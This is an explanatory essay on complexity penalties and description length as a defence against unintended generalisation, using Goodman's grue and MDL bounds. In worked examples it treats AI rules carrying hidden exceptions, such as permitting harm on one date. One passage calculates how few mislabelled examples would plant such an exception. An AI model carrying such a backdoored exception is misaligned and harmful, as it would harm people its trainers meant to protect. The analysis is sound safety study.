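# Complexity penalties as a defence against unintended generalisation

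## Why the same training data fits many rules

A complexity penalty is a term that designers add to a training objective to favour simpler rules among those that fit the examples. Statisticians have long used such penalties to keep models from fitting noise. AI safety researchers also discuss them as a defence against unintended generalisation, where a system learns a rule that does what its trainers want on every training example but not on some other inputs.

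Suppose the trainers want a system to follow the rule "don't harm humans". The system might instead learn "don't harm humans, except on one date" or "don't harm humans who do not have purple hair". The intuition behind the complexity penalty is that both of these rules add a condition to the intended rule, so they ought to take longer to write down.

### What the training loss can tell apart

Training data is a set of examples, each pairing an input with the output the trainers want. A learned rule is a function that gives an output for every possible input, including those that no example covers. A neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers it uses to compute an output from an input, determine its rule. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, describe this as a map from parameters (the weights) to functions. Training usually begins with random weights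 and adjusts them step by step to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs on the examples are from the wanted ones.

The loss adds up errors over the examples and over nothing else. Say the trainers collect ten million situations, none of which falls on the date in question and none of which involves a person with purple hair. Four rules then fit equally well (leaving aside purple-haired people on the date itself):

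| Rule | Situations in the training data | On the date | Purple-haired person, any other day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Date exception | no harm | harm | no harm |
| Hair exception | no harm | no harm | harm |
| Both exceptions | no harm | harm | harm |

Rules that give the same outputs on all the training data have exactly equal losses, because every term in the loss is the same for each rule. Ten million more examples of the same kind would not change this. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is not enough to determine which of several rules is right.

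Trainers normally check a system on examples that they held back from training. This catches a system that has only memorised its training examples, but the held-back examples come from the same source, so they contain no purple hair either. Behaviour on inputs like those in the training data is called in-distribution, and behaviour on inputs of a kind that the data rarely or never contained is called out-of-distribution. The four rules give different results only out of distribution. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their outputs in essentially different ways. They conclude that standard testing cannot give assurance of safety for widely deployed general systems. Goal misgeneralisation is the usual name for cases where a system remains competent in a new situation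 but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that this can happen even when the designers specified the task correctly.

A situation that is very rare in the training data constrains what the system learns almost as little as one that is absent. If one of the ten million situations involves purple hair, and the loss is the share of examples the system gets wrong, the hair exception raises the loss by one ten-millionth.

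Adding purple-haired people to the training data fixes the problem only for purple hair. Someone would also have to think of adding left-handed people, people in a particular town, and so on. If the data leaves out twenty kinds of situation that each need a yes-or-no answer, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to fill in the answers, and each gives a different rule that fits the data. Future dates are even harder to cover, because trainers can simulate examples from them but can't collect real ones.

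### Goodman's emeralds

The date rule is older than machine learning. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman first published the puzzle in 1946 and gave it its familiar form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Fix some time t in the future. An emerald is *grue* if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green, and every one of them has therefore also been grue. The same stones support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and the two generalisations disagree about the first new emerald that anyone examines after t. (No stone has to change colour for this. The definition sorts stones by when somebody examines them.)

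Whether "grue" is more complex than "green" depends on the language used to define them. Most people find "grue" contrived because its definition mentions a time. But Goodman also defined *bleen*, which applies to an object if somebody examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. To a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", we would have to explain that a thing is green if somebody examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen. The time now appears in the definition of "green", so the grue rule is longer in our language but not in theirs. This is awkward for any defence that relies on preferring short rules, because a complexity penalty needs a description language and somebody has to choose it.

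In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) read Goodman's riddle as a problem about describing induction, separate from the older problem of justifying it. Even a guarantee that past patterns continue would not determine what a learner should predict, because the past always contains several patterns that continue in incompatible ways.

### No free lunch

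The no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning is a similar result. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved versions of it in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible ways to label those two, just as four rules remained in the table above. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last. Its average error across the four labellings is one half, the same as guessing at random.

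The same count works for examples other than oatmeal and for any way the learner makes its choice. Every learner scores 50% on the yes-or-no cases it has not seen, when its score is averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs. This includes a learner that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that learning is hopeless only if every labelling gets equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has justified that assumption. They cite an early critique by Rao and colleagues, who say that equal weights simply define "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that almost all of these labellings are patternless. By their bound, at most one bit string in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more, whereas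 the labels in real data sets compress a great deal.

A weaker claim survives the criticism and is enough here. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. Every such learner must therefore have an inductive bias, a preference among rules that does not come from the data. Without that preference, the data carry no information about unseen cases. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this dependence on bias as an inner product between two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every possible target function. Performance then depends on how well the learner's bias matches the targets that actually occur.

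In Bayesian terms the preference is a prior, the weight that a learner gives each rule before it sees data. Mingard and colleagues treat the case in which the examples contain no noise. A rule that fits every example has likelihood 1 and a rule that misses any has likelihood 0, so for two rules f and g that both fit the training set S,

P(f | S) / P(g | S) = P(f) / P(g).

The right-hand side does not depend on the data. If a learner initially assigns the date exception a probability a thousand times lower than that of the intended rule, the ratio is exactly the same after ten million examples.

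Simplicity is the usual candidate for the preference to build into a learning algorithm. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a bias towards simplicity would let a single algorithm succeed in all interesting domains. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) replies in effect that simplicity is a good prior on average but not necessarily the best choice for a given task. That qualification matters more in safety than in most applications, because a system that controls something important relies on one particular rule, and a preference that is right on average may be wrong about that rule.

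### The penalty and where it comes from

A complexity penalty writes the preference into the training objective. Instead of looking for the rule f with the lowest loss, training looks for the rule that minimises

loss(f) + λ × complexity(f).

Here complexity(f) is a number that grows as the rule gets more complicated, and λ (lambda) is a positive number that the designers choose. When two rules fit the data equally well, any positive λ favours the simpler one. A more complicated rule wins only if it lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. With λ at 0.01, for example, a rule five units more complex has to lower the loss by more than 0.05. If λ is too large, a crude rule that fits badly beats all the others, including the intended rule.

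The formula comes from the problem of predicting error on new data. *Complexity Penalties in Statistical Learning*, an introductory essay, derives it for curve-fitting. The data are n pairs of numbers, say the day's temperature and the ice creams sold, and the true relationship is some unknown curve plus random error with variance σ². The candidate rules are polynomials. A polynomial of degree 15 has enough freedom to pass close to all the observed points, and it does so partly by following their random errors, so it predicts fresh points badly. Its training loss is too optimistic. For the best-fitting polynomial of degree p the expected shortfall is roughly

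2σ²(p + 1) / n,

and adding that amount to the training loss gives an estimate of the loss on new data. The correction grows with the degree and with the noise, and shrinks as data accumulate. In the essay's example both the estimate and the true test loss reach their minimum at degree two, so the penalised objective picks the right curve. For most other models nobody has so clean a formula, and practitioners use rougher penalties in the same spirit. Ridge regression, for instance, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients.

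A more general result has the same shape. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound which holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for a rule h drawn from a list of candidates with prior weights P(h):

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ].

R̂(h) is the error of rule h on the n training examples, and R(h) is its expected error on fresh ones. If the prior P gives complicated rules little weight, log(1/P(h)) is large for them and the guarantee is loose, so a simple rule that fits well has a tighter guarantee.

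The guarantee, however, concerns fresh examples from the same source as the training data. Suppose that one person in ten million has purple hair, both in the data and in the world. A rule that differs from the intended one only for people with purple hair then errs on at most one fresh case in ten million. Its expected error is so low that the statistical argument gives almost no reason to prefer the intended rule. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish problems on which a learner generalises poorly from out-of-distribution inputs on which a model fails. So the safety proposal can't rely on the statisticians' justification, even though it uses their formula. It needs the separate premise that the unwanted rules are more complex than the intended rule.

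### Exception rules and shortcut rules

That premise is true of only some unwanted rules. Suppose a trainee cashier spends a week watching a colleague check the age of everyone buying wine and turn away anybody under eighteen, but nobody explains the policy. During that week, no customer pays with a foreign banknote, and every under-age customer comes straight from school.

The trainee could conclude that the rule is to turn away anyone under eighteen unless they pay with a foreign banknote. This is an exception rule, which contains the whole intended rule and adds an unwanted clause, so it usually takes longer to describe than the intended rule. The date rule and the purple-hair rule are also exception rules.

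The trainee could also conclude that anybody in school uniform should be turned away. This shortcut rule fits the week's examples as well as the intended rule does, and it takes less to describe because it doesn't use dates of birth or subtraction. However, it fails to turn away a fifteen-year-old who is out of uniform.

Most shop managers would never worry about the banknote rule, but they might well worry a little about the uniform rule. People prefer simple rules and expect others to prefer them too.

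Trained systems are known to learn shortcuts. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* gives the example of a medical system that flags scans from the hospitals with the most cancer patients instead of learning to spot cancer cells. In an example from the LessWrong post *Value generalisation 2*, a classifier meant to separate wolves from huskies sorts light backgrounds from dark ones, because the wolf pictures had snow in them. CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, describes a game-playing agent that was meant to fetch a coin but learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training.

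The cashier's three candidate rules all fit the week perfectly, so their losses are equal and the penalised objective ranks them by complexity alone. The intended rule beats the banknote rule, as the penalty's proponents hope, but loses to the uniform rule, and raising λ widens both gaps. Training data counts against a shortcut only when it includes an example on which the shortcut fails. One teenager out of uniform that week would have raised the uniform rule's loss above the intended rule's, reversing their order if λ was small enough for the extra loss to outweigh the saving in complexity.

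## Simplicity as description length

A complexity penalty requires a measure of each rule's complexity. The usual measure is description length, the number of bits it takes to write the rule down in some fixed language.

### Codes and the Kraft condition

A code gives every rule its own string of bits, its codeword. Here is one possible code for the four rules from the purple-hair example:

| Rule | Codeword | Length L | 2^−L |
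|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Date exception | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Hair exception | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| Both exceptions | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

No codeword in the table is the beginning of another, so a message needs no separators between codewords. Codes with this property are called prefix-free. Someone who receives 010110 knows that the first 0 is a complete codeword as soon as it arrives, and then reads 10 and 110. If the date exception had the codeword 01 instead, a reader who had received a 0 could not tell whether the codeword was complete.

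Short codewords are scarce. The codeword 0 uses up all the strings that begin with 0, which is half of all strings, so the other rules have to share the other half. In general a codeword of length L uses up a share of 2^−L, and the shares can't add up to more than the whole:

Σ 2^−L(f) ≤ 1, where the sum runs over all rules f.

This is the Kraft condition. Conversely, any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies it belongs to some prefix-free code. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts any assignment of lengths that meets the condition as a complexity measure. The condition allows at most 2^k rules to have a length of k bits or less.

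The values 2^−L(f) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities, with P(f) = 2^−L(f). Conversely, a prior gives each rule a length of −log₂ P(f), rounded up to a whole bit. Each extra bit halves a rule's prior probability, so if adding a date exception to the intended rule takes ten more bits, the resulting rule starts out 1,024 times less probable. Data that both rules fit leave that ratio unchanged.

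The Kraft condition doesn't require code lengths to match anyone's sense of simplicity. A code that gave the codeword 0 to the date exception and 10 to the intended rule would satisfy it just as well. Choosing one code over another therefore needs some further reason.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The best-known attempt to find a code that doesn't depend on taste uses computer programs. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can imitate any other computer, and let its programs form a prefix-free set. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

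K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

the length of the shortest program p that prints x and halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to print it is to quote it. For a rule, the corresponding quantity is the length of the shortest program that returns the rule's output on every input.

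No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That second program might be 50,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Running all the short programs doesn't help, because some of them never stop and no general method can tell which. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), but in general nobody can show that there is no shorter one.

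The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior in 1964. Imagine feeding the universal computer with coin tosses. It receives a particular program p with probability 2^−|p|, so it prints x with probability

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, where the sum runs over all programs p that print x.

The shortest of these programs contributes 2^−K(x), and the whole sum is larger than that by at most a constant factor. Short programs therefore dominate the sum. To predict, Solomonoff's method keeps every program that reproduces the data so far and gives shorter ones more weight. It never discards the date exception, but gives it less weight than the intended rule if the exception's program is longer. Since M is also uncomputable, practical methods replace "all programs" with a narrower code.

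### The two-part objective

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, is the practical version. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels (the wanted outputs), and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In a two-part code she first sends a rule and then whatever Bob still needs to recover the labels exactly. MDL selects the rule f that minimises the total,

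L(f) + L(data | f).

If the rule assigns probabilities to labels, encoding a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability one half takes one bit, one with probability one eighth takes three, and one with probability one takes none. Blier and Ollivier point out that the sum of these code lengths is exactly the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Two-part MDL is therefore the penalised objective from before, with the loss measured in bits over the whole data set and λ equal to 1. The designers no longer have to choose λ, but they still have to choose the code for the rules.

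In the trainee cashier example, suppose that "turn away anybody in school uniform" takes 20 bits and "turn away anybody under eighteen" takes 60. (Both figures are invented.) The under-eighteen rule is right about all 1,000 customers. If the uniform rule is wrong about k of them, Alice has to tell Bob which k, and that takes log₂ of the number of ways to pick k customers out of 1,000. She also has to tell him k itself, but this takes the same number of bits under either rule, so we can leave it out of the comparison.

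| Rule | Errors | Bits for the rule | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School uniform | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| School uniform | 4 | 20 | 35.3 | 55.3 |
| School uniform | 5 | 20 | 42.9 | 62.9 |
| Under eighteen | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

MDL picks the intended rule only when the examples include at least five teenagers out of uniform. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) applies the same kind of calculation to logical rules, so a more complicated rule is preferred only if it saves more bits in describing the examples than it takes to state the added complexity.

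Alice sends the rule only once, but the number of bits needed to correct its errors grows with the number of examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, conclude that the best rule by this measure therefore becomes more accurate and more complicated as data accumulate. A shortcut that errs on one customer in 200 will eventually lose its 40-bit advantage, but one that never errs on the training source will keep it however much data from that source is added.

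If the lengths come from a prior, so that L(f) = −log₂ P(f), then the rule with the smallest total is also the most probable rule by Bayes's theorem. The two rules can differ if the lengths are those of shortest programs and the prior is not derived from them. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a fair coin that happens to produce only zeros. MDL selects a coin that always gives zero, while Bayes's rule with a suitable prior selects the fair coin.

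### Prequential coding

With a neural network, the difficulty is encoding the first part of the message, the weights, efficiently. Writing out each weight as a 32-bit number is a valid code but a very wasteful one. Blier and Ollivier give figures for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Sending the labels with no model takes log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits per image, or 199,000 bits in total. Sending the weights of a network that gets 98.4% of test images right takes more than 8.6 million bits, over forty times as many, before Alice has sent any corrections.

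Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") avoids sending the weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid, who published it in 1984. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the network's architecture, its initial weights and the training procedure, including any random seeds. They then proceed as follows:

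1. Alice sends the first few labels at the full price, since the network knows nothing yet.
2. Alice and Bob each train their copy of the network on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice sends the next few labels, at the price that this partly trained network puts on them.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until no labels are left.

At the end Bob has all the labels and can train the final network himself. Blier and Ollivier sent the MNIST labels this way in 4,100 bits, about 2% of the bits needed without a model, using a network that got 99.5% of test images right.

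The total covers both the labels and the network. To isolate the network's share, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have cost if the final network had been available from the start:

L(final network) ≈ Σᵢ [ log₂ p_final(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ].

Here pᵢ is the network that Alice and Bob had when she sent label yᵢ. Suppose each of the first 50 labels takes 1 bit to send, each of the next 100 takes 0.5 bits, and each label after that takes 0.1 bits. The excess over the final level is 50 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4 = 85 bits, so the description length of the final network is about 85 bits, however many weights it has. On a graph of the loss against the number of examples, this is the area between the curve and its final level. Finzi and colleagues call that area a simple heuristic and also use a more rigorous estimate that compares a teacher network with a student.

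Every bit that Alice sends encodes a label, but excess loss can still count as a description of the network. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer a proof that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the excess is on average at least as large as the description length of the final weights. The code for the weights is based on how often the training procedure produces them. The proof needs a condition that fails for networks that underfit or memorise heavily, and nobody can check the condition directly. The paper therefore also tests the measure on 639 image classifiers, where the excess had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the result doesn't extend to unfamiliar inputs.

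In the prequential sense, a simple rule is one that a particular learner picks up from few examples. Marty and colleagues note that the description length therefore depends on the learner, which may already contain knowledge about the task. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) adds the length of the learning algorithm to get a true upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data.

Prequential coding also can't measure the complexity of an exception that never comes up in the data. If the networks in two training runs give the same outputs on every example at every stage, the runs have identical prequential lengths, even if one ends with a network that makes an exception for purple hair. Measuring how much that exception adds to the length requires training on examples that include it.

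### The Occam bound

Description length has a close mathematical connection to prediction. Suppose that n examples are independent draws from a single source, and that a rule of length L fits all of them. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where the error is the share of fresh inputs from the same source on which the rule is wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues prove this in a few lines. A rule with error p fits n independent examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). If p is larger than the right-hand side of the bound, this probability is less than δ × 2^−L. Adding up over all rules gives at most δ times the sum of 2^−L, and the Kraft condition caps that sum at 1. So the chance that any rule at all breaks its bound is at most δ.

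Take a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01. The bound is

(1,000 × 0.693 + 4.6) / 100,000 ≈ 0.0070,

so with 99% confidence the rule is wrong on at most about 0.7% of fresh inputs. Nearly all of this comes from the length. Raising the confidence to 99.99% adds less than 0.005 percentage points, whereas a rule of 2,000 bits has a bound of about 1.4%.

The bound holds for all rules at once, so it covers whichever rule the learner picks. If the intended rule fits the data and has a finite length, an MDL learner that returns the shortest rule with no training errors never returns one longer than the intended rule. The learner's error is therefore below the bound for the intended rule, even when it picks a different rule.

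This bound, like the one Goldblum and colleagues use, covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. The date exception and the intended rule both have zero error on those inputs, and Yang, Li and colleagues write that disagreement between them on other inputs is "invisible to the IID bound" (IID means independent draws from one distribution).

The bound is only slightly more useful for an exception that is merely rare. If one person in ten million has purple hair, ruling out the hair exception would take a bound below one in ten million, which for a 1,000-bit rule requires about seven billion examples. A data set of that size would contain around 700 purple-haired people, so the trainers could detect the exception from the training loss alone and would hardly need an argument from simplicity.

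### The choice of language

Goodman's riddle showed that the description language can decide which of two rules is shorter.

Kolmogorov complexity partly escapes this dependence, thanks to the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant C such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C for every string x.

This is because U can run an interpreter for V's programs. Putting the interpreter in front of a program for V gives a program for U, so the shortest description on U is longer than the shortest one on V by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and C is the length of the longer interpreter.

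C doesn't depend on x, but the theorem doesn't limit how large C can be. A constant of 100,000 bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can matter a great deal when comparing two short rules, because the theorem guarantees that both languages rank the rules in the same order only if their lengths differ by more than 2C. An exception clause that takes a few dozen bits is well below that threshold if the interpreters are thousands of bits long.

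Goodman's emeralds show how large the effect can be. If a language uses 5 bits each for "green" and "blue" and 40 bits for the condition "somebody examines it before t", then, ignoring the small connecting words, "green" is 5 bits long and "grue" is 5 + 5 + 40 = 50. In a language that has "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, "grue" is 5 bits long and "green" is 50. Each word's length changes by 45 bits, which is consistent with the invariance theorem. Yet the green rule goes from being 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) times more probable than the grue rule to being 2⁴⁵ times less probable.

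Data normally corrects a bad choice of language, because a rule that starts 45 bits behind catches up once its rival has made enough mistakes. Neither emerald rule makes any mistakes before t, so data from before t cannot change their initial ranking.

For rules in English or Python, designers can reasonably use a normal language and avoid one that most people would call perverse, such as a language with "grue" as a basic word. This is harder for the weights of a neural network, which have no obvious normal language. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write each weight as a fraction. The weight 0.1 is then simple, because it is 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 is complicated, because it is 1117/50,000. In the binary format that computers normally use for such numbers, 0.1 has no exact form. Both ways of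 writing weights are sensible, but a network that is simple in one may not be simple in the other.

### Bennett's objection

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, thinks the problem goes deeper than a choice between languages. He starts from a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter about AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts with a version of Solomonoff's prior. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by one formal measure, but only if the measure uses the same universal computer as the agent. Leike concluded that claims about AIXI's performance are "entirely subjective".

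Bennett argues that simplicity is a property of a rule's form, or how it is written, while generalisation is a property of its function, or what it does on each input. Translating a rule into another language changes its length but not its behaviour, so in his view the length can't be what causes it to generalise.

His proof begins with the set of all possible states of the world. A fact is the set of states in which it holds. A vocabulary is a collection of facts. A statement combines facts from the vocabulary, and its complexity is the number of facts it contains. With an ordinary vocabulary, "no harm except on this date" takes several facts. But a vocabulary that contains every possible fact includes one that holds in exactly the same states as that statement. Every rule then has an equivalent one-fact statement, so complexity no longer distinguishes between rules.

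Bennett recommends choosing the weakest statement that fits, meaning the one extended by the most other statements in the language. In his earlier experiments, choosing weak statements instead of simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%. He accepts that simple rules tend to generalise in practice, but attributes this to confounding. He argues that weakness makes a rule generalise, and that weak constraints also tend to have short expressions because people design computer languages to be versatile and natural selection favours versatile organisms.

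Defenders of MDL can answer part of this. Under the definition that Yang, Li and colleagues use, a network's length is that of the shortest implementation of the function it computes, so padding the text makes no difference. The Kraft condition also rules out a language in which every rule is short. Bennett counts facts, but picking one fact out of a vocabulary of N takes about log₂ N bits if all the codewords are equally long. His complete vocabulary therefore makes all rules equally long, not equally short. That amounts to giving every rule the same prior probability, which is the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorem and leaves no basis for learning. His case for weakness likewise assumes that all tasks are equally likely, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald's complaint about equal weights applies to it too. The Occam bound holds in any language that the designers fix before they see the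 data, so a short rule that fits many examples comes with a guarantee about how well it generalises, whether or not its shortness is the cause.

This answer works only for inputs from the training source, because the bound covers only those. On the unseen date, Bennett's objection still stands, because the penalty favours the intended rule only if the designers' language happens to describe it in fewer bits than the rule with the exception. His own criterion, which selects the weakest rule consistent with the training data, would probably do worse here. A rule that permits harm on one date forbids less than the intended rule, so it is weaker and the learner would prefer it.

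## What an exception costs in bits

In a language without odd basic words like "grue", a rule with an exception normally takes more bits to state than the intended rule. The number of extra bits determines how improbable the exception is before training and how much misleading data would make a learner adopt it.

### One date in a century

Suppose the description language expresses "don't harm humans, except on 14 March 2061" by writing out the intended rule and then adding a clause. Assume that 10 bits are enough to say that an exception follows and that it concerns a date. A century has 36,525 days, so if all dates have codewords of equal length, naming one takes log₂ 36,525, or about 15.2 bits. The exception adds 25.2 bits in total, and the rule containing it has

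2^−25.2 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

of the intended rule's prior weight, or about one part in 37 million.

However, there are 36,525 such rules, and together they have 2^−10 (about 0.1%) of the intended rule's weight. The number of dates cancels out, so in a language that covered a thousand years, each date would take 18.5 bits but the total would still be 2^−10.

A learner that picks the shortest rule can ignore this total, because it compares the intended rule with each exception rule separately and the intended rule is always 25 bits shorter. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, call this approach static MDL and describe it as omnipresent in machine learning. Training a neural network with a penalty and then using only that network approximates static MDL.

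The total does matter to a learner that averages over rules, as Solomonoff's method does. On any day, only one of the single-date rules permits harm, so the learner gives harm a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. If it chose its actions at random with those probabilities, it would have about a 0.1% chance of harming someone during the century. If it always took the more probable action, it would never harm anyone. A learner that instead drew one rule at random by weight, and kept it, would have a 0.1% chance of ending up with an exception for an unknown date.

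An exception could also depend on a place, a name or a password instead of a date. Each kind of condition could have its own 10-bit clause, and about a thousand such kinds would together have as much weight as the intended rule. A rule drawn at random according to these weights would then contain an exception about half the time, even though the intended rule would still be the shortest.

Picking a single rule works well here only because exceptions take extra bits. Poland and Hutter give an example where exceptions take no extra bits. One rule always predicts 1, each of the others switches permanently to 0 at a different step, and all the rules have equal weight. Suppose a learner scores each possible next symbol by the best single rule that predicts it. It will give 0 and 1 equal probability at every step until the last possible switch. With one step a day and 36,525 rules, this lasts a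 century. Averaging over the same rules gives a switch on the first day a probability of only 1 in 36,525. Averaging is therefore more robust to a language that encodes exceptions in too few bits.

### Memorable dates

Giving all dates codewords of equal length is a simplification. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, works out the probability that Solomonoff's prior assigns to a 0 at step n when the sequence has so far contained only 1s. This probability is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number n. For most n it is no more than about 1/n, but it is much larger for numbers with short descriptions.

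If we count days from the start of the century, day 32,768 is 2¹⁵. The range contains sixteen powers of two, so picking one takes 4 bits. If the words "a power of two" take another 5, specifying the date takes 9 bits instead of 15.2, and an exception on that day is about 70 times more probable than one on a typical day. Hutter admits that this looks odd but doesn't think it absurd, since people did expect major software problems on 1 January 2000. He also shows that the probabilities for all n add up to a finite total, so only a few dates can be much more probable than the rest.

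A harmless day in the training data eliminates the rule with an exception on that day, but not the rules with later exceptions. Exceptions that occur at random are much easier to rule out. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) considers a learner that gives half its prior weight to "all ravens are black" and spreads the other half evenly over the possible fractions of black ravens. After seeing 100 black ravens, it is about 99% confident that all ravens are black, because most of the other fractions would probably have produced a raven of another colour by then.

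### How many wrong labels it takes

Wrong labels can make the exception rule win. Suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong at random and that the learner's code allows for this. A contrary example, a simulated one from 14 March 2061 whose label permits harm, has probability 0.01 under the intended rule and takes 6.64 bits to encode. Under the exception rule the same label has probability 0.99 and takes 0.01 bits. Each contrary example therefore saves

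log₂(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 6.63 bits.

Three contrary examples save 19.9 bits, less than the 25.2 bits the exception takes. Four save 26.5 bits, which makes the rule with the exception the shorter description overall. A correctly labelled example from the same date has the opposite effect, so the contrary examples have to outnumber the correct ones by at least four for the exception to shorten the description.

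This will rarely happen by accident. If the data contain four examples for each date, the chance that all four are wrong on a particular date is one in 100 million, and the chance of this on any of the 36,525 dates is about one in 2,700. Suppose instead that the clause took 10 bits and the date took none. Two contrary examples would then be enough for an exception, and with two examples per date we should expect accidental exceptions on three or four dates in the century. The 15.2 bits for specifying the date compensate for the number of dates on which such an accident could happen.

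Each contrary example saves more bits when the data are cleaner. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, each one saves almost 10 bits and three are enough to justify an exception, whereas with 10% wrong it takes eight. None of these numbers depends on the size of the data set, so somebody who wanted to plant a date exception in an MDL learner would need the same four examples among ten million as among ten thousand.

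### Purple hair and narrow concepts

The hair exception refers to two ideas, "hair" and "purple". Suppose the language has codewords of equal length for 32 bodily features, and likewise for 16 colours. Hair then takes 5 bits and purple takes 4. Adding 10 bits for the clause gives 19, which is 6 fewer than the date exception takes. Three contrary examples outweigh those 19 bits.

A language without words for hair and purple would have to define both, perhaps in terms of pixel brightness, which might take thousands of bits. Hutter handles such differences with conditional complexity, K(ν | y), which is the length of the shortest program for ν on a computer that also receives the background knowledge y. If y includes what hair and purple look like, the exception rule only needs to refer to them. Hutter says that extra knowledge never misguides, because it can't make the true rule longer (apart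 from a constant) and so can't weaken his bound on the total number of errors. But background knowledge can shorten an exception rule much more than the intended rule, and the penalty depends on the difference between their lengths.

The exception might not need its own clause, because it can be hidden in the meaning of a word, as with "grue". Suppose nobody in the training data has purple hair, and the system's concept of a human comes entirely from that data. The concept might then exclude anyone with purple hair. The system's rule is still "don't harm humans", as the trainers intended, so a penalty on the rule's length has no extra clause to act on.

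A penalty could also cover the concept itself, but whether that would help depends on how the system represents the concept. If the system identifies humans with a checklist of features, hair colour is an extra item, so the penalty favours the shorter checklist that omits it. If the system identifies them by overall resemblance to people in the training data, hair colour matters by default, and the penalty favours the narrow concept because ignoring hair colour takes an extra instruction.

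*Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a similar example. Trainers teach a system to make money without committing crimes by rewarding its legal plans and penalising its criminal ones, but none of the training examples involves a child. The system might learn not to murder adults without learning not to murder children. The essay distinguishes this from ignorance about the world, such as not realising that food containing arsenic will kill people. According to the essay, more capable systems should overcome that sort of ignorance. But a system can know that children are humans and still have learned a rule that applies only to adults.

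Whether a penalty would help here again depends on the language. If "human" is a basic word, "adult human" needs a second word, so the rule that protects only adults is longer. If instead "adult" and "child" are basic words of 8 bits each and "human" is not, "adult" takes 8 bits while "adult or child" takes at least 16. The rule that protects only adults is then a shortcut rule, and the penalty favours it.

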